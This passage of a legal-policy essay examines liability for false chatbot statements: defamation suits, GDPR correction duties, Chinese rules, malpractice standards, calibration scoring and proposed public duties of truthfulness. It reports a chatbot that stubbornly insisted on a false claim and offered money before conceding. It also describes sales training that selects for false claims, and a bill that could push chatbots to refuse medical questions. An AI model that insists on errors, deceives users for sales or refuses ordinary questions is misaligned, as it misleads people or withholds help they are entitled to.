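Wolf River also has unusually good evidence of harm. It alleges that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google displayed, even after the chief executive had explained that it was false. The company first put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, but no court has yet tested these figures. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because of these losses and because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the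 case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. It was still awaiting trial when Quinn Emanuel reviewed it later that year.

### Every reasonable step

In the EU, the electrician could demand a correction without suing for defamation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay, in light of the purpose for which they use it. They must also be able to show that they comply. The law protects living people, not companies, so it would not help a European company in Wolf River's position.

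The privacy group noyb has used this rule against OpenAI twice. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could not block it without also blocking other information about him. In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer was an invented story that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

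By the time of the second complaint, ChatGPT could search the web for information about people and no longer produced this story about Holmen. Noyb argued that the falsehood might still remain inside the model. Neither complaint had led to a published decision by the end of 2025, so the authorities had not explained what "every reasonable step" means for a chatbot.

What reasonable care requires depends on whether the duty covers the model or only its answers. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, but accepted that people have rights over what a chatbot displays about them. For Holmen, the answers matter most. A duty to erase every trace of an association from a model's billions of numerical settings would be very hard to meet and even harder to check, whereas anyone can check the answers by asking the chatbot about him.

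A disclaimer is unlikely to satisfy the duty. In May 2024 a taskforce of EU data protection authorities concluded that users are likely to take ChatGPT's statements about people as fact. It welcomed warnings that output may be wrong, but found them not enough to comply with the accuracy rule.

The GDPR might also give the electrician damages that he would struggle to get under ordinary German law. People can claim compensation for financial or emotional harm that a breach causes. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that once there is a breach, the organisation has to prove that it was not at fault. The electrician would still have to prove the breach and show that he lost work because of the false answer.

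### China's change of standard

China considered requiring AI-generated content to be true, but then chose to require providers to make an effort instead. In April 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules that required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate" and held providers responsible as the producers of that content. Providers would have had to filter any prohibited output that they discovered or a user reported and, within three months, retrain the model or take similar steps to prevent it from recurring.

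The final rules took effect that August. They require "effective measures" to make output more accurate and reliable, taking account of the type of service. They drop the general three-month deadline, although providers must still act promptly against illegal content and correct the model. A regulator now has to identify something the company failed to do, whereas the draft would have put every developer in breach as soon as its model made a factual mistake.

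The Hangzhou Internet Court had to decide what companies owe their users in a case that Chinese media reported in January 2026 as the country's first over an AI hallucination. A man named Liang had asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about its campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested he sue in Hangzhou. It admitted the mistake only after he showed it the university's official information. Liang sued the company for 9,999 yuan.

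The court dismissed his claim. It held that the chatbot was not a legal person and could not make a binding promise, and that nothing suggested the company had meant to be bound. It treated the chatbot as a service and applied ordinary fault-based liability rather than the strict liability that applies to defective products. Providers must keep out content that the law prohibits, but they need not guarantee that every other answer is accurate. They must also warn users clearly about the system's limits and use standard industry measures to improve accuracy.

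The court found it sufficient that the company had displayed warnings in its app and user agreement and used retrieval to support its answers. Liang also failed to prove actual loss or show that the error had affected his decisions.

A judge can easily check this standard by looking at the warnings and asking what other companies do. Its weakness, which Hand identified in *The T.J. Hooper*, is that an entire industry may neglect a useful precaution. The result seems fair for the mistake about a campus, which the user recognised and which did him no harm. But the standard would be a poor guide to the woman's case, where a wrong dose can kill.

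### The standard of a doctor or lawyer

For medical and legal answers, a court could instead ask what a competent professional would have done. Doctors and lawyers commit malpractice when they fall below their profession's standard and harm a patient or client. A pharmacist who told the woman to take ten times her dose would almost certainly fail that test.

In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that AI tools used in hospitals are already subject to some oversight, including licensing, malpractice liability and medical device regulation. Consumer chatbots fall outside that system, although about a third of US adults reported using AI for health information or advice as of March 2026.

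One lawsuit could help close that gap. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI in a California state court, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He would have to prove that earlier treatment would have made a difference.

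A New York bill, S7263, would make the operator of a chatbot liable for harm from advice that only a licensed professional may lawfully give, even if the operator had notified users that they were talking to a machine. Malpractice law compensates patients for careless advice, but under the bill a company could be liable for an answer that a good doctor would also have given, because a chatbot has no licence. The safest response for companies would be to refuse such questions, including those from people who can't afford a doctor.

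A rule that keeps to the professional's standard of care would avoid this problem, but a court would have to choose the right comparison. A doctor can examine a patient and read the medical record, while a chatbot may have only what the user has typed. A court can still expect it to do what a careful doctor would do on the telephone, such as asking about symptoms and sending urgent cases to hospital.

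DeVerna and colleagues describe a case in which this might have helped. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT and replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors later asked ChatGPT a similar question. They reported that it suggested bromide without a specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know, which they presumed a medical professional would do.

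Legal advice shows how the standard can apply to deployers. Restrepo and colleagues emphasise that lawyers remain responsible for everything they file, whatever software drafted it. In their hypothetical example, a law firm's chatbot tells clients the wrong deadline for bringing a claim, and they expect the firm to face a malpractice risk. A firm whose chatbot answers clients already has a professional duty to supervise those answers. If a developer's general-purpose chatbot gives the same wrong deadline to someone without a lawyer, the developer has no professional relationship with that person, who would therefore need a new rule or an ordinary negligence claim.

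Any of these claims can fail for lack of a record. The doctors in the bromide case never saw the man's original conversation, so they could not know exactly what ChatGPT had told him. DeVerna and colleagues recommend that users have a legal right to their own health conversations with an AI system. They also recommend that harmful exchanges be reported and investigated the way bad reactions to medicines are, to reveal patterns that no single doctor could see. A regulator could easily check whether a company keeps such records and hands them over on request, though storing them risks leaking sensitive information.

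The right of access would let the woman show a court exactly what the pharmacy's chatbot told her, but the electrician would need a record of somebody else's conversation. A narrower version of the temporary record-keeping that Lidsky and Daves propose would give him most of what he needs. The company would keep only the answers in which its chatbot accused a named person of a crime, and would remove the user's identity. He could then find out what the chatbot had said about him, and when, without learning who had asked.

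## The case for calibrated statements of confidence

Even a careful company's model may sometimes be wrong, and a calibration standard would excuse those errors as long as the model expressed no more confidence than was justified. The argument is that a speaker who cannot always be right can still avoid claiming more certainty than they have. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that language models can abstain when uncertain. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot had given the woman the same wrong dose but had told her that it was unsure and that she should check the leaflet. It would not have misled her about how far she could rely on its answer.

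US law already treats some false confidence as fraud. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, as paraphrased in a Varsity Tutors guide for bar exam candidates, a speaker can commit fraud by expressing more confidence in a statement than they have. A dealer who assures a buyer that a car has no hidden rust, when he only hopes so, is lying about how much he knows. Fraud requires the speaker to know that they are overstating their confidence. A calibration standard would drop that requirement and hold a company responsible for any system that sounded more confident than its record justified.

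### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of its claims that are true equals its stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues trace this definition to the statistician Philip Dawid, who wrote about weather forecasters in 1982. They also describe a weaker test, which compares only average confidence with average accuracy. A miscalibrated system can pass this test if its errors cancel out. For example, if it gave 60% confidence to answers that were always right, and 100% confidence to an equal number that were right 60% of the time, both averages would be 80%.

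To apply the stronger test, an auditor asks many questions with known answers, groups the replies by stated confidence and counts how many in each group are right. The table shows these counts for 1,000 hypothetical answers from the pharmacy's chatbot.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 61 | 61% | +1 |
| 80% | 300 | 234 | 78% | −2 |
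| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% | −10 |

The gaps in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, but the gap in the last row is too large. At 95% confidence, a calibrated system would have made about 30 mistakes in 600 answers, and this one made 90. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is 6.7 percentage points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error. It is convenient for comparing systems, but it doesn't show that nearly all the miscalibration is in the answers that customers had most reason to trust.

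### Making honesty the best policy

A regulator that penalised overconfidence would have to choose its formula carefully, because some formulas would reward exaggeration. Suppose it fined companies according to the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a true answer as 1 and a false one as 0. A system with a 70% chance of being right would face an average penalty of 0.42 if it stated 70%, but only 0.30 if it stated 100%.

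Squaring the distance solves the problem. The result is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Let p be the real chance that an answer is right and q the confidence that the system states. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the system gets the lowest average penalty by stating its real chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

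The Brier score also rewards knowledge, which calibration alone does not. Suppose two chatbots each get 70 of 100 questions right. The first states 70% confidence every time. The second states 98% on 50 questions, getting 49 right, and 42% on the other 50, getting 21 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide which answers to check. The second's average Brier penalty is 0.13, compared with 0.21 for the first.

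In a more extreme example from Kalai and colleagues, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. They suggest it may often be better to withhold such answers, particularly from users who disregard low-confidence warnings.

### Answering only above a threshold

Few people want a percentage after every sentence. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that stated its exact confidence could say it was "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday. They instead propose a scoring rule for tests whose instructions state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is positive only when p is greater than t.

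With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 version of the paper). A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. With a 70% chance, it would lose an average of 0.2 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

The threshold reflects how bad a mistake is compared with how useful a correct answer is. A made-up meaning for an acronym does less damage than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to the real harm in every application, and accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them. A regulator of drug information would have a narrower task and could decide, for example, that a chatbot should state a dose only when its confidence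 is at least 99%, which would set the penalty for a wrong dose at 99 points.

An auditor can test the same model at several confidence thresholds and compare its accuracy and error rates. Kalai and colleagues call good performance on this test behavioural calibration. The model has to give the most useful answer it is sufficiently sure of, which may be "sometime in autumn" instead of an exact date, but it never has to state a percentage.

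In the 2026 version of their work, Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. Every model scored higher at each penalty when the researchers had it answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. SimpleQA is deliberately hard and newer models have since come out, so these scores are a poor guide to everyday use today.

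The result of such an audit can depend on how the instructions are worded. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told to answer multiple-choice questions only if their confidence exceeded a stated percentage. A prompt that worked for GPT-4o failed for Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 prompts on Gemma, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% at the highest threshold. A regulator would therefore need to try several wordings before concluding that a model was overconfident.

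*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the same rule, and notes that the rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that it knows its chance of being right. This weakens the claim that any speaker can avoid overconfidence, because doing so takes some knowledge of one's own limits. But a company can partly supply that knowledge by testing its chatbot. If the chatbot gets only 85% of questions about children's doses right in testing, the company can display that figure or have the chatbot decline those questions, even if the model can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

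### Hedges and disclaimers in law

Heller's letter about Easipower contained a hedge as well as a disclaimer. Heller remarked that the figures in the enquiry were larger than it was used to seeing, which cast doubt on the contract Hedley Byrne had in mind. Only the hedge gave Hedley Byrne a specific reason to doubt Easipower, but the House of Lords rejected its claim because of the disclaimer.

A disclaimer can thus defeat a legal claim without indicating how reliable the answer is. In *Walsh v. Jones Lang Lasalle* (2017), Ireland's Supreme Court similarly ruled against a buyer who had relied on a wrong floor area in an estate agent's brochure. The brochure carried a general disclaimer but did not indicate that this figure was doubtful.

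A general disclaimer of responsibility suits two banks better than a chatbot and a patient. As *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* points out, the enquirer had asked for the reference on the basis that it would come without responsibility, so both sides understood who bore the risk. A chatbot company attaches the same disclaimer to every answer, so it can't help a user tell a doubtful answer from a sound one. A court applying a calibration standard would give that disclaimer little weight, and would give much more to a sentence such as "I could not find this dose in the official leaflet."

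Existing duties to warn could support a requirement for hedges of this kind. Product liability law often obliges sellers to warn about dangers they know or should know about, and a vague warning may not be enough. A company whose own tests show that its chatbot often gets children's doses wrong knows what to warn about, unlike the publisher in *Winter*, which had not checked the text.

### Italy's commitments from DeepSeek

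Italy's competition authority has already obtained better warnings from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AGCM (2025) closed an investigation into whether DeepSeek had told users enough about hallucinations. The company's chatbot already displayed a notice that its output was AI-generated and "for reference only", but the authority found the notice too generic, and it was in English even when people wrote in Italian.

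DeepSeek promised to display a permanent notice in Italian below the chat box, telling users to always check the answers because they may contain inaccuracies. It agreed to put a similar notice on its sign-up page, translate its terms of use, and add another warning to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data more carefully, training the model further on specialised questions and answers, and giving it access to current and authoritative sources.

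The authority made these commitments binding without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. The company faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million if it does not keep them, and repeated failures can lead to a suspension of its business for up to 30 days. In April 2026 the authority announced that it had also obtained commitments on warnings from the French developer Mistral and from NOVA AI, a service that offers access to several chatbots (AGCM, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*, 2026).

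Nearly all the new warnings are disclaimers. The one inside medical answers is more prominent than a notice at the foot of the page, but it appears whether the answer is right or wrong, so the woman could have learned nothing from it about her own dose. The authority considered the notices enough to resolve its complaint and welcomed the technical work as an addition.

The AGCM decision sets no numerical target for reducing hallucinations, so it would be hard to prove that DeepSeek had done too little. An auditor could more easily check a commitment based on calibration. For example, DeepSeek might promise that at least 98% of the medical answers its chatbot gives without hedging will be correct in an independent test.

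### What "probably" means

An auditor has to turn hedges into numbers to check them, and people disagree about what the words mean. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each hedge a range of values instead of a single number. A language model wrote 20 sentences around each hedge, and evaluators scored how confident the sentences sounded, producing up to 180 scores per hedge. The researchers then fitted a probability distribution to the scores. The evaluators appear to have been language models too, so the scores may not match how a patient reads "probably".

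A regulator could reduce the disagreement by defining each term as a range of probabilities. The UN's climate panel, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. A pharmacy's chatbot could use a similar scale and show the percentages to customers who don't know the scale.

Researchers have also examined whether models' wording matches their internal confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a language model rates how decisive each claim sounds, and the researchers compare that rating with the answering model's confidence in the claim. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, and 0 means they are reversed. A score of 0.5 means they are unrelated, as when a model sounds certain about everything.

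Earlier findings reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) are discouraging. Models hedged little and chose their hedges inconsistently. In a 2023 study, models reported an average of 94% confidence in their own explanations, regardless of how good the explanations were. A 2025 study found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. If the same is true of drug questions, a frightened patient may learn less about the uncertainty than a calm one. Further training with the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* improved the match between models' hedges and their confidence.

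A model's wording can match its internal confidence perfectly and still fail a calibration standard. If the pharmacy's model gives the same mistaken tenfold dose every time, its internal confidence is high, and a firm tone reflects that confidence accurately. But the patient needs to know how often answers in that tone are true. An auditor therefore has to compare the wording with the facts as well as with the model's internal confidence.

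### Why one wrong answer proves little

Suppose the chatbot had told the woman that it was 90% sure of the dose. One mistake would not show that it was miscalibrated. Even four mistakes in 20 answers given with 90% confidence would be weak evidence, since a calibrated system would make at least that many about 13% of the time. Forty mistakes in 200 such answers would be strong evidence, since a calibrated system would make that many less than once in 10,000 tries.

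To prove overconfidence, the woman would therefore need the chatbot's answers to many other questions. A regulator can collect these by testing the chatbot, and a large group of customers suing together could demand the company's test results. A single claimant could use the same evidence, but she would also have to show that a properly hedged answer would have made her check the leaflet. This makes the standard better suited to regulators and group claims than to individual lawsuits.

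The regulator would have to choose its questions carefully, because good results on one subject can hide bad results on another. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence. 900 are about shop opening hours and similar matters, and 873 of those are right. The other 100 are about drug doses, and only 77 are right. In total, 950 answers are right, so the chatbot looks perfectly calibrated even though it is badly overconfident about doses. A pharmacy regulator should test doses separately.

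Calibration also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. A chatbot that was right 90% of the time when it said it was 90% sure of a dose would meet the standard, but a pharmacist who was only 90% sure would look the dose up. For drug doses, the rule also needs a confidence threshold below which the chatbot must not give a dose.

### Hedged accusations

Adding "probably" to a statement of fact does not turn it into an opinion, so the hedge would not protect the company from the electrician on that ground. The guide from Varsity Tutors illustrates the distinction between fact and opinion in the law of misrepresentation with a used-car seller. Calling a car the best on the lot is mere sales talk, but saying that it has never been in an accident is a factual claim. Whether someone has a conviction is also a matter of fact.

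In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to give opinions a blanket exemption from defamation law, because calling a man a liar can imply a factual claim even after the words "in my opinion". Similarly, if a chatbot tells a homeowner that an electrician "may have" a fraud conviction, the homeowner will assume there is some reason to think so. English courts distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect him, and that there are grounds to investigate him. All three can be defamatory. The hedge may reduce the damages, but the homeowner could still hire someone else.

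A chatbot should not accuse a named person of something unless it has found a reliable source for the accusation, however well it can estimate the odds. Suppose it says of 1,000 electricians that each has a 10% chance of having a fraud conviction, and 100 of them do. The chatbot is perfectly calibrated, yet the 900 without convictions may lose work. A stated doubt can help a patient decide whether to check a medicine's leaflet, but it doesn't help the electricians, who never see it.

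## The case for a public duty of truthfulness

Unlike the woman in hospital and the electrician, most people who receive a false answer lose too little to consider suing. Suppose a chatbot gives two million travellers an outdated rule about hand luggage, and each pays €3 more than necessary. Together they lose €6 million, but none of them would hire a lawyer over €3. A group action might recover the money if somebody noticed the pattern. If the chatbot gives two million people a wrong account of a famine, they lose no money, and no court would award them damages. The Hangzhou court dismissed Liang's claim partly for this reason.

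Supporters of a public duty think these errors do the most damage in total, because people rely on shared knowledge to learn, argue and vote. They compare the harm to pollution, where each exhaust pipe emits too little for any one neighbour to sue over.

### Careless speech

Wachter et al., of the Oxford Internet Institute, call such output careless speech. Under their definition, the text must respond to a prompt that calls for facts, and an average user must reasonably take it as truthful. It must also have at least one of these faults: it contains an error, omits vital context, gives no sign of uncertainty, presents one school of thought where several are well established, cites no sources, cites sources that don't support it, or summarises a real source wrongly.

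The request does not have to sound serious. The researchers' examples include a pirate-style biography of one of them in which ChatGPT got his place of birth wrong.

Careless speech is a broader idea than hallucination, because an answer can be careless even if every sentence in it is true. A student who asks how philosophers have understood the self might get an accurate summary of European philosophers that mentions no one else. Wachter et al. worry more about subtle faults that only an expert would notice than about obvious fabrications.

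The researchers expect two kinds of damage to society. The first is that the majority's version of history may crowd out others, because models favour whatever appears most often in their training text. Safety training can add to this if it makes a model refuse to discuss violence against a minority. The second is that errors can spread from one generation of models to the next. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of the Scots Wikipedia by looking up English words one at a time and keeping the English sentence structure. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it produced what they describe as accented English. They expect models to help other enthusiasts write wrong entries that look expert enough to survive, and later models to be trained on those entries.

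The evidence for these long-term harms was thin in 2024. The researchers relied mainly on experiments in which image models got worse after training on their own output, and they acknowledged that nobody could yet fully describe the damage. A legislature can act on a plausible risk before anyone has measured it, but it would then struggle to tell whether the new duty had helped.

### Where European law requires the truth

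Wachter et al. found no general duty to tell the truth in EU law or human rights cases. Freedom of expression protects incorrect statements unless they infringe somebody's rights, such as the right to reputation. According to them, the European Court of Human Rights has ruled that people have no right to be protected from false content, and it declines to arbitrate questions of historical fact. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mostly binds public bodies and rarely applies directly to companies.

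They did find narrower duties in particular fields.

| Field | Existing duty | Why it is hard to apply to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Provide accurate and reliable information | Courts define journalists broadly, but whether the term covers AI companies is unsettled |
| Advertising | Do not mislead consumers | It fits a tool that writes advertisements better than a general chatbot |
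| Science | Search honestly for knowledge and do not fabricate results | The main international text covers higher education, and the European charter for researchers is not binding |
| Education | Teach in an objective, critical and pluralistic way | It binds states and schools |
| Archives and libraries | Keep accurate records for the public | It comes from national laws about public institutions |

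Wachter et al. consider archives and libraries the most promising model for the duties of general-purpose chatbots, because people also use chatbots to look things up. A library has to keep accurate records, but it does not guarantee that its books are correct, and a good library holds many that are wrong. Its duties are therefore a reasonable basis for requiring a chatbot to quote sources faithfully and draw on a wide range of them, but a weak basis for requiring its statements to be true, which Wachter et al. also want.

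The duties of scientists are a closer analogy, because they concern what a researcher asserts. But they are more like a rule about honesty and care than a rule about truth, since universities discipline researchers for fabricating results, while an honest researcher whose theory turns out to be wrong normally keeps her job.

EU law leaves room for a new statute. The Court of Justice has allowed restrictions on business that serve the public interest, including a ban on marketing wine as "easily digestible". Wachter et al. argue that protecting shared knowledge is an interest of comparable weight, though they admit that existing cases don't establish this.

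### What has changed since the survey

The survey describes the law as it stood in May 2024. The EU was then negotiating an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and to link a company's fault to an AI system's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. This barely weakens the argument, because Wachter et al. expected the directive to fail against careless speech. A claimant would still have needed a concrete injury, and a company is not at fault for failing to tell the truth if it has no duty to do so. The new Product Liability Directive, which was still a draft when they wrote, is now law and has the same gap.

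German case law has moved in the direction they hoped. They relied on a 2013 decision of the Federal Court of Justice about Google's autocomplete function, which had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after a businessman's name. The court held Google responsible for the suggestions, but required it to act only once it knew of the problem. The Munich judges went further in 2026 and treated Google as directly responsible for its AI summaries. Both cases were about a claimant's reputation, so they don't cover a bad summary of an event such as a famine.

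The EU's AI Act imposes a duty of accuracy only on "high-risk" systems, such as those that score exams, sort job applications or form part of certain medical devices. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life, and the instructions for use must state that level and how the provider measured it. The Act sets no minimum figure. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

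Developers of general-purpose models have no comparable duty. They must document how they trained and tested a model, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Wachter et al. thought technical standards might count misinformation among these risks, but doubted they would include careless speech. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 supports their doubt. Everyday inaccuracy is not among the four risks that its signatories must always examine, which are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

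The accuracy duty might therefore apply to the pharmacy's chatbot from 2028, if it counts as a medical device, but would almost certainly not apply to the chatbot that generated the false claim that the electrician had a conviction.

### A duty owed to everybody

Wachter et al. propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech, which would bind providers of both general-purpose and specialised models. Companies would have to align their models with reliable facts, draw on diverse and representative sources instead of whatever is most frequent in the training text, and report to public institutions and civil society on how they did this. They would consult the people affected on contentious topics, and the public would take part in decisions about further training. The researchers want to change companies' priorities because they think developers now build for engagement and ease of use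 and treat factual content as secondary.

The proposal doesn't specify a regulator, a tolerable error rate or a penalty. A regulator would be the natural enforcer, since the duty is meant for cases where no individual has a claim worth bringing. The Italian competition authority has already played this role with DeepSeek.

A regulator enforcing a public duty could act before anybody was hurt and would judge the chatbot's output as a whole, unlike a court hearing the woman's negligence claim. It might have specialists check 5,000 randomly chosen answers. If they found 150 clear errors, the estimated error rate would be 3%, give or take half a percentage point. If most of the errors were about medicines, the regulator could order the company to fix those answers or stop giving them.

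One wrong answer would not normally breach such a duty, and a good overall record would not excuse the company from compensating the woman if it had been careless about doses. A fine would go to the state, so she and the electrician would still need their own claims.

The public duty differs less from reasonable care in how much it demands than in other respects. A company can nearly always reduce errors further by spending more, answering more slowly or refusing more questions, so a duty to "minimise" them needs a limit. The regulator could set that limit with the Learned Hand test, but damage to public knowledge is much harder to price than the sunken barge in the case that produced the test.

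### Negligent falsehoods and a higher standard for machines

*Truthful AI* offers a more specific test. Evans and colleagues are especially concerned about falsehoods that something actively selects for, which they call AI "lies" even if the system doesn't intend to deceive. Suppose a shop trains its sales chatbot to increase sales, and false claims about battery life lead more customers to buy. Training will then favour those claims, even though nobody at the shop decided to lie.

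Their standard of avoiding negligent falsehoods covers these claims without requiring anyone to establish what the chatbot intended. It also becomes stricter as technology improves, because it depends on what a system could feasibly have recognised as false. A system that can look up court cases can catch an invented one more easily than a system could in 2021.

The law doesn't hold ordinary people to a general duty of truthfulness. It punishes some lies, such as perjury and fraud, but mostly ignores careless remarks. Evans and colleagues argue that AI could meet a stricter and more precise rule. People who faced a penalty for every mistake would be afraid to talk, and enforcing the rule would mean monitoring private conversations. A chatbot has no such fear or privacy to protect. An evaluator can ask it the same question a thousand times, and the developer can correct every copy at once.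 A model's mistake can also mislead millions of people, far more than a neighbour's would.

This is a convincing reason to test machines more strictly than people, but it doesn't remove the free speech objection, which rests on the rights of readers.

Evans and colleagues imagine certification bodies, which would test a system before its release, and adjudication bodies, which would judge particular statements afterwards. If the electrician found out about the answer, he could complain to an adjudicator about the invented conviction without proving lost income, and the adjudicator could settle the matter by checking court records.

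### Who decides what is true

Somebody has to judge whether a statement is false, and a government could abuse that power. Evans and colleagues themselves warn that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda.

Governments already attach political conditions to accuracy standards. China's 2023 rules call for accurate output and require it to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma to avoid. The order covers only government purchases, but if a similar one bound every developer, each new administration could change which ideas count as dogma.

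Evans and colleagues would limit the danger by targeting egregious falsehoods and leaving room for reasonable disagreement. They suggest that evaluators penalise only overconfidence when a question can't be settled. A chatbot could say that minimum wages do not seem to reduce employment much in most places and that many people read the evidence differently, but it could not flatly state that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment. One reader objected that people often disagree about whether a statement is controversial. Someone who believes that vaccines cause autism, for example, will insist that the question is open. Evaluators would still have to decide which questions are settled, and political pressure would concentrate on that decision.

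Wachter et al. reply that no single body, public or private, should be the sole arbiter of truth. They want the duty to govern how a model supports its claims rather than impose one authoritative body of knowledge. This reply has merit because a regulator can check whether a cited source exists, whether the summary matches it and whether the output indicates uncertainty without taking sides in a political dispute.

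Their plan for public consultation is less convincing as a safeguard. They criticise language models for turning truth into a matter of majority opinion, but a consultation also collects opinions. It can help decide whose perspectives belong in an account of a civil war, but it can't establish the right dose of a drug.

Another option is to have several evaluators. In an online discussion of the paper by Evans and colleagues, one participant suggested letting people choose whether to adopt a truthfulness standard and which of several competing bodies should apply it. That would make capture harder, since a government would have to control all of the bodies. But if companies made the choice, they would look for the most lenient body, and those most willing to mislead would choose none. A regulator could prevent this by making evaluation compulsory and assigning evaluators at random. Another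 participant feared that multiple regulators would merely produce several regimes of censorship and propaganda.

Even honest evaluators make mistakes. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* argues that a truthfulness standard is meant to enforce truth but requires credibility, meaning whatever the evaluators accept. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced as a "FACT" that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it later changed its position. An evaluator who relied on that announcement would have penalised chatbots for correctly saying that the virus was airborne.

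Without an official evaluator, developers would still decide what counts as accurate, as they already do when they choose which sources to trust and which answers to reward. Users who dislike one company's choices can switch to a competitor, but a regulator's mistake would bind every company. That is a good reason not to let a regulator rule on open questions, even if companies handle them badly.

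A duty limited to clear falsehoods can still cover subtle errors, which most worry Wachter et al., because an error can be hard to notice without being contested. They cite a case in which ChatGPT wrongly listed explicit consent as a necessary legal basis for processing personal data under the GDPR. Most readers would miss the mistake, but a specialist could quickly confirm it by reading the regulation. A wrong dose and an invented conviction are errors of the same kind. A public duty is easiest to defend for facts like these, which users can't easily check and experts don't dispute. It is much harder to defend for a one-sided history of philosophy, where the regulator would have to decide which thinkers a fair answer must include.

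## Whether false statements can be eliminated or reliably measured

A law requiring every chatbot statement to be true would be pointless if no developer could comply, and even a modest standard needs a way to tell who has met it. The first stage of training pushes a model towards some falsehoods, but developers can prevent many of them in the finished product by having it decline to answer. Counting the remaining falsehoods is not straightforward, because a single set of answers can yield several very different error rates.

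### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, worked out how often a model should be expected to invent facts that follow no pattern, such as a private person's birthday. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday.

The number of false statements depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text. Suppose the text contains a million posts about people's lunches, and 200,000 of them describe a lunch that no other post mentions. Each of those 200,000 lunches would be new to someone who had read all the other posts. Someone who has read all million posts should therefore expect the next one to describe an unfamiliar lunch about 20% of the time. Statisticians have used this estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, since the 1950s.

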